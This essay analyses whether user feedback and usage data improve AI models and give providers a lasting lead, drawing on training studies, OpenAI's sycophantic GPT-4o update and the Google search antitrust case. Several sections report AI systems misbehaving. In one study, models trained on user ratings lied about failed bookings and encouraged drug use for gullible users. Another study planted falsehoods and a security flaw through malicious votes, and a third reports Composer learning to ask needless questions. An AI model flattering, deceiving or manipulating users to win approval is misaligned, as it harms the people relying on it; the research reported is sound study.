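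| Training data | Vicuna, MTBench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MTBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

GPT-4o-mini produced the best training data for the short questions when it was shown the complaint, but the worst for the long ones, on which Vicuna scored lower after training than before. Results from the LMSYS conversations were similar, except that the complaint made no difference to Mistral on the short questions.

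Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The targeted data may help only with easier tasks, or the WildBench requests may already state clearly what the user wants, so that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes follows them less closely. Suppose someone asks for a packing list and then adds that she is travelling with a baby. GPT-4o-mini sees both messages and writes a list that includes nappies, but the training example pairs that list with only the first message, which doesn't mention a baby. After thousands of such examples, a model may start adding things nobody asked for.

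Mistral improved far more from training on GPT-4o-mini's answers than from training on users' reactions. Its MTBench score nearly doubled when it trained on the answers GPT-4o-mini gave to random requests. This method, called distillation, requires at most people's questions.

The complaints were also noisy. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find them. By their own labels, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. A model might have learned more from a cleaner set of complaints.

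*DRIFT* got a better result on WildBench with a different method. It paired each reply that had annoyed a user with a new reply from the model being trained, and pushed the model towards its own reply. Training on all the complaints raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 48.7 to 51.7, and that of one with 14 billion from 55.1 to 58.3. Complaints can therefore help on hard requests, though some of the gain may come from moving a newer model away from an older one's replies. The smaller model's score fell to 37.9 when it was instead pushed towards replies that had satisfied users.

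### Scoring every word with the user's next message

A thumbs down marks a whole answer as bad, but usually only part of it is. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to locate that part without a judge or a rewritten answer. The method relies on models often being good at correcting themselves after a user complains.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." The method takes the answer the model already gave and calculates the probability of each token twice, once as before and once with the complaint added to the prompt. The signal for a token is the logarithm of the ratio:

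Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's next message, yᵢ is the token at position i, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before it. π is the probability the model assigns to the token. The example might look like this, with invented probabilities.

| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
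| YES | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.17 |
| the comma | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.5 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The comma gets the largest penalty, because that is where the model continued when it should have stopped. The rest of the sentence is almost inevitable after the comma, so the probabilities of those words barely change. Training then uses a policy gradient, as it does for Cursor's Tab, except that each token has its own reward. The model becomes a little more likely to say YES and much less likely to continue after it. If the user had changed the subject instead, the two sets of probabilities would have been nearly equal and the model would have learned almost nothing.

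Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 conversations chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
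| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These improvements are small, and most of them depend on the selection, which kept about 3% of WildChat. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained more on general requests (37.9 to 46.1) but got worse at mathematics and coding. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the replies in the same conversations lowered its score on general requests to 18.9. So the useful part of these logs was what the users wrote back, because the replies came from old models that were weaker than Qwen3-4B.

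The method works much faster when it adapts a model to one person's tastes. After a model trained on only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred it to the original more than 85% of the time. According to *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), rewards based on shoppers' behaviour mainly improved a shopping system's recommendations, while shoppers' criticism in the chat mainly improved its replies.

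The log-ratio also shows how a customer's know-how could pass into the weights. When the prompt includes the claims handler's note about one-sided hail, the word "approved" in the model's draft becomes less likely, so training makes the model more cautious about similar claims. But the method would treat a note about her own company's policy wording the same way, and the model would learn one insurer's rule as if every insurer had it.

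### Corrections, preferences and changes of subject

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two. A language model splits each user message into parts and judges, for each part, whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. If so, the part is a "Fix", such as a factual correction. If it only narrows the choice among good answers, as a request for a cooking analogy does, it is a "Spec". A new request, or a remark too vague to act on, is "Null".

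When Qwen3-8B sorted the parts of real user messages this way, it labeled 19% as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. Most of what Nadella calls "exhaust" would therefore either reflect users' tastes or teach a model nothing. These shares are rough because Qwen3-8B makes sorting mistakes.

Li and colleagues used Fixes to change how the model answers everyone, and Specs to train a separate add-on that checks a finished draft and adjusts it if needed. On a benchmark with simulated users, their system raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while the log-ratio method, fed whole messages, reached 49.6. Real feedback helped less. With it, a second model, Ministral3-14B, improved by 3.8 points at following exact instructions but by only about one point on new requests from the same collection of chats.

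The likely reason is that simulated users give more usable feedback than real people do. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific, supported and something a model could act on. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real people. Any result that depends on simulated users probably overstates what a provider would gain from its customers' feedback.

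### Mistakes that only the user notices

Providers could do without chat feedback if their models found their own mistakes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by planting errors in 2,000 good answers. In one, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only inactive ones. A model then had to improve the answer, either on its own or with a simulated user's explanation of the fix. They also ran a similar test on 1,000 pieces of real feedback.

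| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

User feedback helped the smaller model more than the larger one. If that holds as models improve, each complaint will be less useful to the leading laboratories than to a company that is catching up. Even when users said only that something was wrong, their feedback helped a little, raising the larger model's rate by about three percentage points.

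The planted errors are stronger evidence because Don-Yehiya and colleagues knew the right fix. For the real conversations, a language model judged whether each new answer did what the user's message had asked, which favors answers written with that message in view. Human checkers agreed with that model only slightly more often than chance would predict. The team had first removed feedback that suited only one person, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe, leaving about 48% of the feedback.

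They then looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which of the two answers was better. For the larger model's answers in real conversations, it chose the corrected one 34% of the time, often preferring an answer with better style that still contained the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is why Liu and colleagues found so little benefit, since a language model judged the answers there too. That can be only part of the explanation, because a language model also judged the answers to the short MTBench questions, where the complaints did help.

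This result favours Nadella's side of the argument. If neither the model nor its judge notices a mistake, a laboratory can't remove it by having its models mark one another. A person has to point it out, who could be a customer or a paid expert. But these tests measured correction while the model was answering, with no training, so they don't show whether training would make the correction last.

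### A model that trains every night

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a model that keeps learning from its work for weeks. In 127 simulated "lives", a small model did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. Most lives took place in a simulated online shop, with a test each morning scored out of 100. When the true outcome determined which attempts were accepted, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two. Five models that could see the user's words while judging their own work continued for a year and finished with an average score of 5.

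Kongsilp then built a separate reader that looked only at users' reactions. Its second version mistook politeness for success. When one simulated shopper got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, the reader gave the attempt full marks. One to three lessons like this caused three of five lives to collapse after their first night of training. The third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict. Four of its five lives came close to the best possible score for two weeks, but with only about two lessons a day their scores fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

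Even a perfect reading of feedback fails if the user can't see what happened. In a second setting, the model served airline and shop customers who couldn't see the company's database. They sincerely thanked it for bookings it had got wrong, and 80% of the lessons the reader picked out were failures. The share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4%.

The models were tiny and the users were simulated, and in the shop the models mostly learned to finish a purchase. A provider's researchers would also notice a collapse and go back to an earlier checkpoint. But polite customers who can't check the work are common. Someone who asks an insurer's chatbot to register a claim will usually thank it before she knows whether it has done so.

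### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It finished releasing an update to the GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

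OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem that week to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI didn't measure how much of the damage came from the thumbs signal, so the episode doesn't isolate that signal's effect.

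An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.5w  
flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w

The honest answer scores higher as long as the weight w is below one third. It scores 0.75 to the other answer's 0.54 when w is 0.1, and 0.65 to 0.62 when w is 0.3, but 0.60 to 0.66 when w is 0.4. Someone who raised w in small steps would see the honest answer win each time until one step reversed the result.

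The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as did the reward it was supposed to check, so both could miss the same problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

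The company promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This is difficult because users click within seconds, while the consequences of bad advice may take months to appear.

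### Approval is not benefit

Someone who asks whether to leave her job may enjoy hearing yes, and she rates the answer before she knows how the decision turns out. Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how far a model can exploit such early ratings. They took a small, safety-trained open-weight model and trained it repeatedly on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within a few rounds, it learned to please them in harmful ways. When bookings failed, the model claimed that they had succeeded, because the user could not see the error. In therapy-like chats, it encouraged drug use when the user wanted to hear that this was fine.

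The model also learned which users to do this to. Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated patients independent-minded and a few gullible. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model identified them from hints in their descriptions and gave everyone else sensible advice. An A/B test would be almost useless for detecting this. If approval among that 2% rose from 40% to 90%, average approval would rise by one percentage point, which the provider would see as a small improvement.

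Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. Mixing in safety training, or having another model filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others. The experiment's weakness is that the researchers programmed the simulated users to reward bad advice, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. It shows what training will do if such users exist, but doesn't measure how many there are. ChatGPT's update and the needless questions that Composer learned to ask were much milder, but in all three cases the reward rose while users were served worse.

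### Votes cast in bad faith

Some users may mislead a model deliberately. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person with an ordinary account, who can only write prompts and vote on the answers, could plant a falsehood in a model that other people use. They worked with small open-weight models and simulated the provider's training on feedback. After training on 2,000 votes, 200 of them malicious, a model chose a false statement about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model also began to write a known security flaw into 60% of its answers to certain coding requests. Its scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a provider that checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

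How often the false news succeeded depended mostly on the number of malicious votes and much less on their share of the total. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still succeeded 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

These rates, apart from the one for code, come from multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the false news, the models mostly answered from their earlier training. Even with 5,000 malicious votes in a set of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of open answers. Commercial providers may have filters that the researchers couldn't test. The researchers told the major providers about the problem.

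The finding is awkward for sceptics, who say that any one customer's lessons vanish among millions of others. If a hundred consistent votes can move a model towards a falsehood, a hundred consistent corrections from claims handlers might teach it something true about hail. The finding also means the data is harder to use, because a provider has to look for coordinated voting and limit how much one account can contribute. Such filters will sometimes discard feedback from a real expert who keeps making the same point.

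### An experiment that would settle the value

The public experiments have two limits in common. They use small models, mostly with between 4 and 14 billion weights, and many of their logs record people talking to OpenAI models from 2023 that made mistakes current models no longer make. A provider could run a better test on its own model. It would train four copies with the same amount of computing power:

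- one on conversations together with the users' follow-up messages;
- one on the same conversations with the follow-ups swapped at random between them;
- one on expert or synthetic tasks that cost as much as collecting and cleaning the chats;
- one with no extra data, as a baseline.

If the copy with swapped follow-ups improved as much as the copy with the real ones, the gain would have come from the prompts or extra practice, not from the users' reactions. Comparison with the copy trained on expert tasks would show whether chat data is worth its price. The provider would also have to test all four copies on people whose companies had contributed no data.

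It should count outcomes instead of approval. For an insurer, the outcome could be whether a claims decision still stood six months later, and for the tax form, whether the authorities accepted it. A language model could help sort the results but shouldn't decide which answer was better, given how often Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge preferred the one with the mistake.

The differences would probably be small, so the test would need many people. Suppose 60% of cases end well with the baseline and the provider wants to detect a rise to 61%. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16p(1 − p)/d² cases, where p is the starting rate and d is the difference. That gives 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01² = 38,400 cases per group, or about 154,000 for all four. A large provider handles that many conversations in minutes, but a university would struggle to collect them and has no frontier model to train.

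## Whether more users give a lasting lead

If a provider learns something from its users and its competitors soon learn the same thing elsewhere, the provider has a better product but no advantage. People who expect the advantage to last usually have in mind a loop in which a popular product collects more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users, who supply more data. Investors call this a data network effect. Nadella assumes something like it when he says that the value goes to whoever owns the learning infrastructure.

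The term "data network effect" comes from the ordinary network effect, in which a telephone becomes more useful as more people buy one. A new telephone subscriber helps the others immediately because they can now call her, but a new chatbot user helps others only if the provider is allowed to train on her chats, learns something from them that other users need, and releases a model improved by it. In *Data-enabled learning*, the economists Hagiu and Wright conclude that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

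### What the loop needs

Hagiu and Wright's companion article, *Is knowledge power?*, describes the ways the loop can fail. Most of its examples are consumer products, but the conditions apply to AI models too.

| The lead lasts longer if | Hagiu and Wright's examples | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| buyers care about what the data improves | They do for TikTok's recommendations, but they choose a television for its picture | Partly, since pretraining on public text supplies much of a model's ability |
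| more use keeps teaching the product something | A smart thermostat soon knows its owner's habits, so Nest's competitors could catch up | Mainly in rare cases |
| competitors can't copy the improvement | They can copy a visible software feature, but not a call centre's better staffing | They can train on a model's answers, though the terms forbid it |
| competitors can't get similar data | Footage from shops is easy to buy, but data on TikTok users' tastes is not | They can use synthetic tasks and paid experts |
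| one customer's data helps other customers | A thermostat's data helps one household | The rule about one-sided hail helps every insurer, but one insurer's policy wording helps only that insurer |

Hagiu and Wright distinguish within-user learning, where data helps only the customer who supplied it, from across-user learning, where it helps others. Within-user learning doesn't win new customers, but it makes existing ones less likely to leave. For example, someone who has used ChatGPT with memory for two years would have to explain herself all over again to a competitor's model. A provider can therefore keep customers without knowing anything its competitors don't. Hagiu and Wright think a company is safest when it has both kinds of learning.

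Data can also lose its value. Cursor's training loop needs reactions to the current version of its model, so each release makes the old reactions less useful. A company that bought Cursor's records from last spring would get much less from them than Cursor did at the time. Any advantage comes from having many users now, and Cursor would lose it if they left.

The company with the most data does not always win. Hagiu and Wright point out that a newcomer with more left to learn gains more from each extra customer, so it can afford to charge less or give its product away. If its algorithm is also better, it may overtake a larger competitor.

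### How much the millionth example adds

Statistics gives a rough idea of how quickly more data stops helping. Suppose developers accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time, and a provider estimates this rate from n recorded reactions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake in the estimate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true rate, here 0.3.

| Reactions recorded | Standard error |
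|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points |

The error in an estimated acceptance rate shrinks with the square root of the number of reactions, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate only ten times as precise. Whether the extra precision matters depends on the decision. Under a simplified version of its reward, Cursor's Tab model should show a suggestion if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. If the true chance is 30%, there is a 38% chance that developers will accept two or fewer of the first ten suggestions, which would make a good suggestion look like a bad one. With 10,000 reactions, the estimate will almost certainly be on the right side of 25%, and another 990,000 are unlikely to change the decision.

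Now compare a provider that handles one million requests a day with one that handles 100 million.

| Kind of situation | Smaller provider, per day | Larger provider, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs once in 100 requests | 10,000 examples, error 0.46 points | 1,000,000 examples, error 0.05 points |
| Occurs once in 100,000 requests | 10 examples, error 14.5 points | 1,000 examples, error 1.4 points |

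Both providers have all the data they need on the common situation by the end of the first day. In the rare one, the larger provider can already make good decisions while the smaller one is nearly guessing, so scale helps mainly with rare cases. The smaller provider would need 100 days to reach 1,000 examples, which gives the larger one a lead of about three months if the situation doesn't change. If it concerns a programming library that is updated every few weeks, the smaller provider never catches up.

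The calculation exaggerates the smaller provider's difficulty because it treats every situation as separate. A neural network transfers what it learns between similar situations, so a model that has seen many database queries can use what it learned from them on an unusual one. But the calculation also ignores that rare cases can be worth more than common ones. Hagiu and Wright give the example of software that warns drivers of collisions. Reaching 90% accuracy takes a moderate amount of driving data and 99.99% takes far more, but only the higher accuracy makes the system safe enough to rely on. The same could be true of an agent that handles insurance claims. If it makes a serious mistake in one claim out of 50, somebody has to check them all, whereas the insurer might let it work alone if it makes one in 10,000.

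### What Google's search logs were worth

Web search is the best-studied case of a company using its users' behaviour to improve a product. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying device makers, browser developers and phone companies to make it the default. His remedies opinion, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), describes in detail the feedback loop between search use and search quality.

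Americans enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its competitors combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. NavBoost, one of Google's main ranking systems, is essentially a huge table of queries and the results people clicked. It covers 13 months of use, and Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data. In a one-week sample of 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google and Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

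The court found that scale matters most for rare, local and recent queries. Rare queries make up about a third of Google's traffic and 90% of all distinct queries. Bing and DuckDuckGo testified that they struggle with queries they have hardly seen. Users notice and leave, so the smaller engines get even less data. Mehta concluded that scale was "a cornerstone of Google's success".

Google didn't get all this data through the loop, however. Part of its lead came from being the default search engine under the contracts that the court condemned, which covered about half of all American queries. The court also found that RankEmbed, a newer Google ranking model, gives better results than earlier models while training on a hundredth of the data, which favours the sceptics. Results improved for rare queries in particular, because RankEmbed handles language well enough to find relevant pages that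 lack the user's exact words. A better algorithm therefore replaced a great deal of data where data was supposed to matter most. RankEmbed still learns partly from Google's search logs, though, and the court thought nobody had established where returns to more data begin to diminish.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much Bing would improve if it could learn from Google's clicks. The share of Bing searches in which someone clicks a result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, and Bing's market share would change by only about one per cent. In a field experiment, they also paid some Google users to try Bing, and many then chose to keep it. In a January 2026 revision, they estimate that removing habit, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality would double Bing's share. By this account, Google's data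 improved its results, but inertia did more to keep its users.

Mehta gave two reasons why the estimate might be too low for other cases. It covers only desktop computers, where Bing is already the default on many machines and about as good as Google. On mobile devices Bing has 1.3% of queries against Google's 94.9%, so it has more to gain there. Smaller search engines might also gain more than Bing. A witness for DuckDuckGo, which stands to receive the data, said it would probably speed up the company's development by years.

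The court was much less persuaded by the government's argument that search data also gives Google an advantage in AI. Google had considered pretraining its Gemini models on clicks and queries but decided the benefit was too small to justify it, and evidence from Microsoft and OpenAI indicated that they don't pretrain on such data either. Google does use some "Search data" to train the model that writes the AI summaries above its results, but the government never established what kind or how much, or showed that it made Gemini's answers better than competitors'. Mehta therefore refused to make Google share the data it uses to train AI models. His finding concerns search logs and the evidence the government brought in 2025. Records of people correcting an AI agent might be more useful, since they contain the agent's mistakes.

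### The order to share the data

The court ordered Google to give certain competitors, including AI companies, the records that two of its ranking systems use. These records include the query, the user's language, location and device type, the results Google showed, and what the user clicked or hovered over. Google must provide them at least twice, up to a limit the court has yet to set, and must provide part of its web page index once. It doesn't have to share the ranking models, the scores its paid raters give pages, or its advertising data.

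Google's economist warned that sharing data would weaken everyone's incentive to innovate, because competitors could rely on Google's work and Google couldn't keep the rewards of its own. The government's economist replied that competitors would still need to stand out and that stronger competition would push Google to improve. Google also feared that a competitor could use the data to train a language model that mimics its rankings. The court considered this fear exaggerated, since the competitor would still have to build everything around the model. AI providers have a similar fear that competitors will distill their models.

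The final judgment came in December 2025 (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). Google asked to postpone the data sharing during its appeal, but on 7 May 2026 Mehta refused for the time being because sharing was still months away (MLex, 2026). The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, and Google can then ask again. Both sides are appealing and have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google is also fighting a European Commission order to share search data, arguing that the order would expose people's private searches without enough anonymisation (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

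If the sharing goes ahead, it will be the first large test of how a leader's usage data affects its competitors. Researchers could then check whether the competitors' results improve most on rare queries, and whether users switch to those competitors.

### Grok 4.5 and the price of Cursor

In AI, the strongest support for the loop seems to be Grok 4.5, which SpaceX and Cursor trained together, and SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering both developers' exchanges with agents and existing software, so the model could learn how developers work and how agents use their tools. Cursor called Grok 4.5 its most intelligent model.

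It is unclear how much the usage data improved Grok 4.5, and therefore whether SpaceX was paying for that data, because several other things changed at once. Grok 4.5 is in a larger class of model than Cursor's previous model, Composer 2.5, and larger models usually perform better. Its training also included science and mathematics problems, research papers and office work. Cursor created new reinforcement learning tasks because models had stopped learning from the old ones. Engineers described a problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the practice environment. Some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to make.

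Cursor published no version of Grok 4.5 trained without its data, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these causes contributed to the improvement. "Cursor data" can include code that developers had open, which is mostly more text of a familiar kind, and records of developers rejecting edits, which are a much rarer kind of data. Only the rejections are what Nadella means by corrections, and Cursor doesn't say how many there were.

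Cursor left its own benchmark, CursorBench, out of its published results because an earlier copy of the company's code had accidentally ended up in the training data. This gave the model an unfair advantage on the benchmark, and Cursor couldn't tell how large it was. The company has removed the code from the data for future models and is revising the benchmark.

Cursor believes that accidentally training on one company's code made the model better at that company's tasks, which is within-user learning. That would give a company a reason to want a model trained on its own code, but it doesn't suggest that the model would get better at other companies' tasks. The accident also shows how easily code can get into a training set unintentionally.

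The purchase price is also a poor measure of the data's value, because SpaceX got Cursor's subscribers, engineers, editor and training methods too, and the chance to sell its own models to people who already used the product. Cursor's website now carries the notice ["Cursor is now Grok Build"], so SpaceX evidently wanted the product itself. A buyer may also pay to keep a company away from competitors.

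### Getting by with fewer users

Composer 2.5 started from the same open-weight model as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied's *Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that within about two months, Composer's scores rose 11 points on CursorBench, six on a public test of software bugs in several programming languages and seven on a test of work in a command-line terminal. Because the underlying model was the same, the gain came from Cursor's further training, including the 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks.

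A provider can produce something like a user's complaint without a user, as Cursor does by inserting written hints during training. Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. One mistake among hundreds of actions hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor's software goes back to that moment and inserts a reminder that lists the available tools. With the reminder, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Training then moves the model towards giving those probabilities without the reminder. Kleine Buening and colleagues did much the same, using a user's next message instead of an inserted hint.

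The method works only for mistakes that the provider already knows how to recognise. Cursor's staff can write a reminder about missing tools, but they couldn't have written the developer's remark about her warehouse. Synthetic tasks have a similar limit, because models are rewarded only for what the automatic tests check. Cursor says that its models' communication style and their judgement of how much effort a task needs matter to users, although existing benchmarks measure them poorly. Users' reactions may be most useful for improving these qualities. The synthetic tasks also depend partly on usage, since Cursor builds them from real codebases and knows from its customers what kinds of work to imitate. Cursor introduced the hints and the extra tasks at the same time, so Composer 2.5 doesn't isolate the value of synthetic tasks, just as Grok 4.5 doesn't isolate the value of usage data.

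If users' data gave a large and lasting lead, the chatbot with the most users should have pulled well ahead of the others. Mehta's 2025 opinion includes Google's estimates of daily queries in March 2025.

| Chatbot | Queries per day |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion |
| Meta AI | more than 200 million |
| Gemini | 140 million |
| Grok | 75 million |
| DeepSeek | 50 million |
| Perplexity | 30 million |

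OpenAI put its share of American use at about 85% in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini and 3% for Anthropic's Claude. Yet the court found that companies constantly overtook one another in quality and that many new ones had entered the market. Anthropic had perhaps a thirtieth of ChatGPT's users, but by the summer of 2026 its Claude Fable 5 was among the strongest models available. Anthropic has many business customers, whose work may be more instructive than ordinary chat, but it doesn't train on their content by default, so that content can't explain how it caught up.

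This evidence counts against a decisive lead from usage data, but not against a modest one. ChatGPT might have been worse without its users' feedback, and its competitors might have caught up by spending more on computing power. Some of them may also have learned from ChatGPT, through distillation or through the many conversations people have posted online. In that case the data would still be valuable, but ChatGPT's competitors would have benefited from it too.

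### Labels that experts give on purpose

A company can ask its experts to judge examples instead of waiting for users to react. Bridgewater wanted a model to sort the news articles, research reports and emails that reach its analysts every day. Its June 2026 paper, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, describes six such tasks, which the fund's investors find trivial to do but hard to explain. For instance, an article about a small company's share sale is financial news but of no interest to someone who invests in whole economies.

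With a prompt that merely stated the task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with Bridgewater's investors only about half the time. The investors then wrote better instructions and split one task's labels into "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant". That raised accuracy to around 75%, and automatic methods of improving the prompts did not raise it further. The best of these models, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%, below the minimum of 80% that Bridgewater wanted.

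The team trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, on labelled examples. It first bought labels from outside firms whose staff weren't investment experts, and the results were poor because many of the labels were wrong. Having experts check every label would have cost too much, so the team trained a model on the bought labels and had it label the same examples. Where its labels differed from the bought ones, either the example was hard or the bought label was wrong, and only those examples went to the experts. After training on the corrected set, Qwen3-235B made 15.3 mistakes per 100 unseen documents instead of 21.8, and cost less than a thirteenth as much to run.

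Good labels alone were not enough. Without the best way of mixing the six tasks during training, or without one change to the training formula, the model would have scored below the best frontier model. Bridgewater also chose the tasks and counted its own investors' opinions as the right answers, so its trained model was bound to have some advantage over models that had only instructions. The fund published the work with Thinking Machines Lab, whose training service it used and praises. Still, a follow-up had a similar result. In August 2026, Bridgewater reported that a model trained to write database queries was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on an expert-checked benchmark, at 12% to 15% of their cost. The team again stressed how much damage wrong labels do in training.

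One label from an expert can be as informative as many reactions from users. If a yes-or-no signal is right with probability q, its usefulness for estimating the truth is roughly proportional to (2q − 1)². To use invented figures, this is 0.81 for an expert who is right 95% of the time and 0.04 for a user reaction that is right 60% of the time, so one expert label is worth about 20 such reactions. A provider with millions of users can easily collect 20 reactions for each expert label, so scale can make up for random noise, but not for errors that all point the same way. When customers thank an assistant for bookings it got wrong, as they did in one of Kongsilp's simulations, more thanks make the provider more confident in the wrong conclusion.

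The experiment doesn't settle the argument over exhaust. Models from providers that had served hundreds of millions of people still lacked this fund's judgement, and a company with a few experts and a free model could supply it. That supports the sceptics, as well as Nadella's advice that firms should train their own models. But the frontier models probably lacked this judgement because investors' work at firms like Bridgewater had largely stayed out of their training data, so the experiment doesn't show what they would learn if that data included such work.

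The way Bridgewater found its most useful examples even supports Nadella's argument. It sent its experts the cases where a model and a label disagreed. An insurer's claims handler produces similar cases every day, at no extra pay, when she rejects a model's draft. Her rejections are less reliable than deliberate labels, but they come from an expert and show where the model fails. A provider allowed to train on them would get something much closer to Bridgewater's labels than to a stranger's thumbs up. How far this would help other insurers depends on how much of her judgement they share. Two hedge funds, for example, might reasonably disagree about which articles are interesting.

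### A comparison that would settle it

SpaceX's AI unit could test the value of Cursor's data by training Grok 4.5 again. The second version would have the same size, computing power and practice tasks, but it would use other code and model-generated agent sessions instead of the trillions of tokens from Cursor. Both versions would attempt tasks from companies that had contributed no data, on a benchmark free of Cursor's code. Training a large model twice is expensive, so the company could run the comparison on a smaller one first, though the result might not hold at full size.

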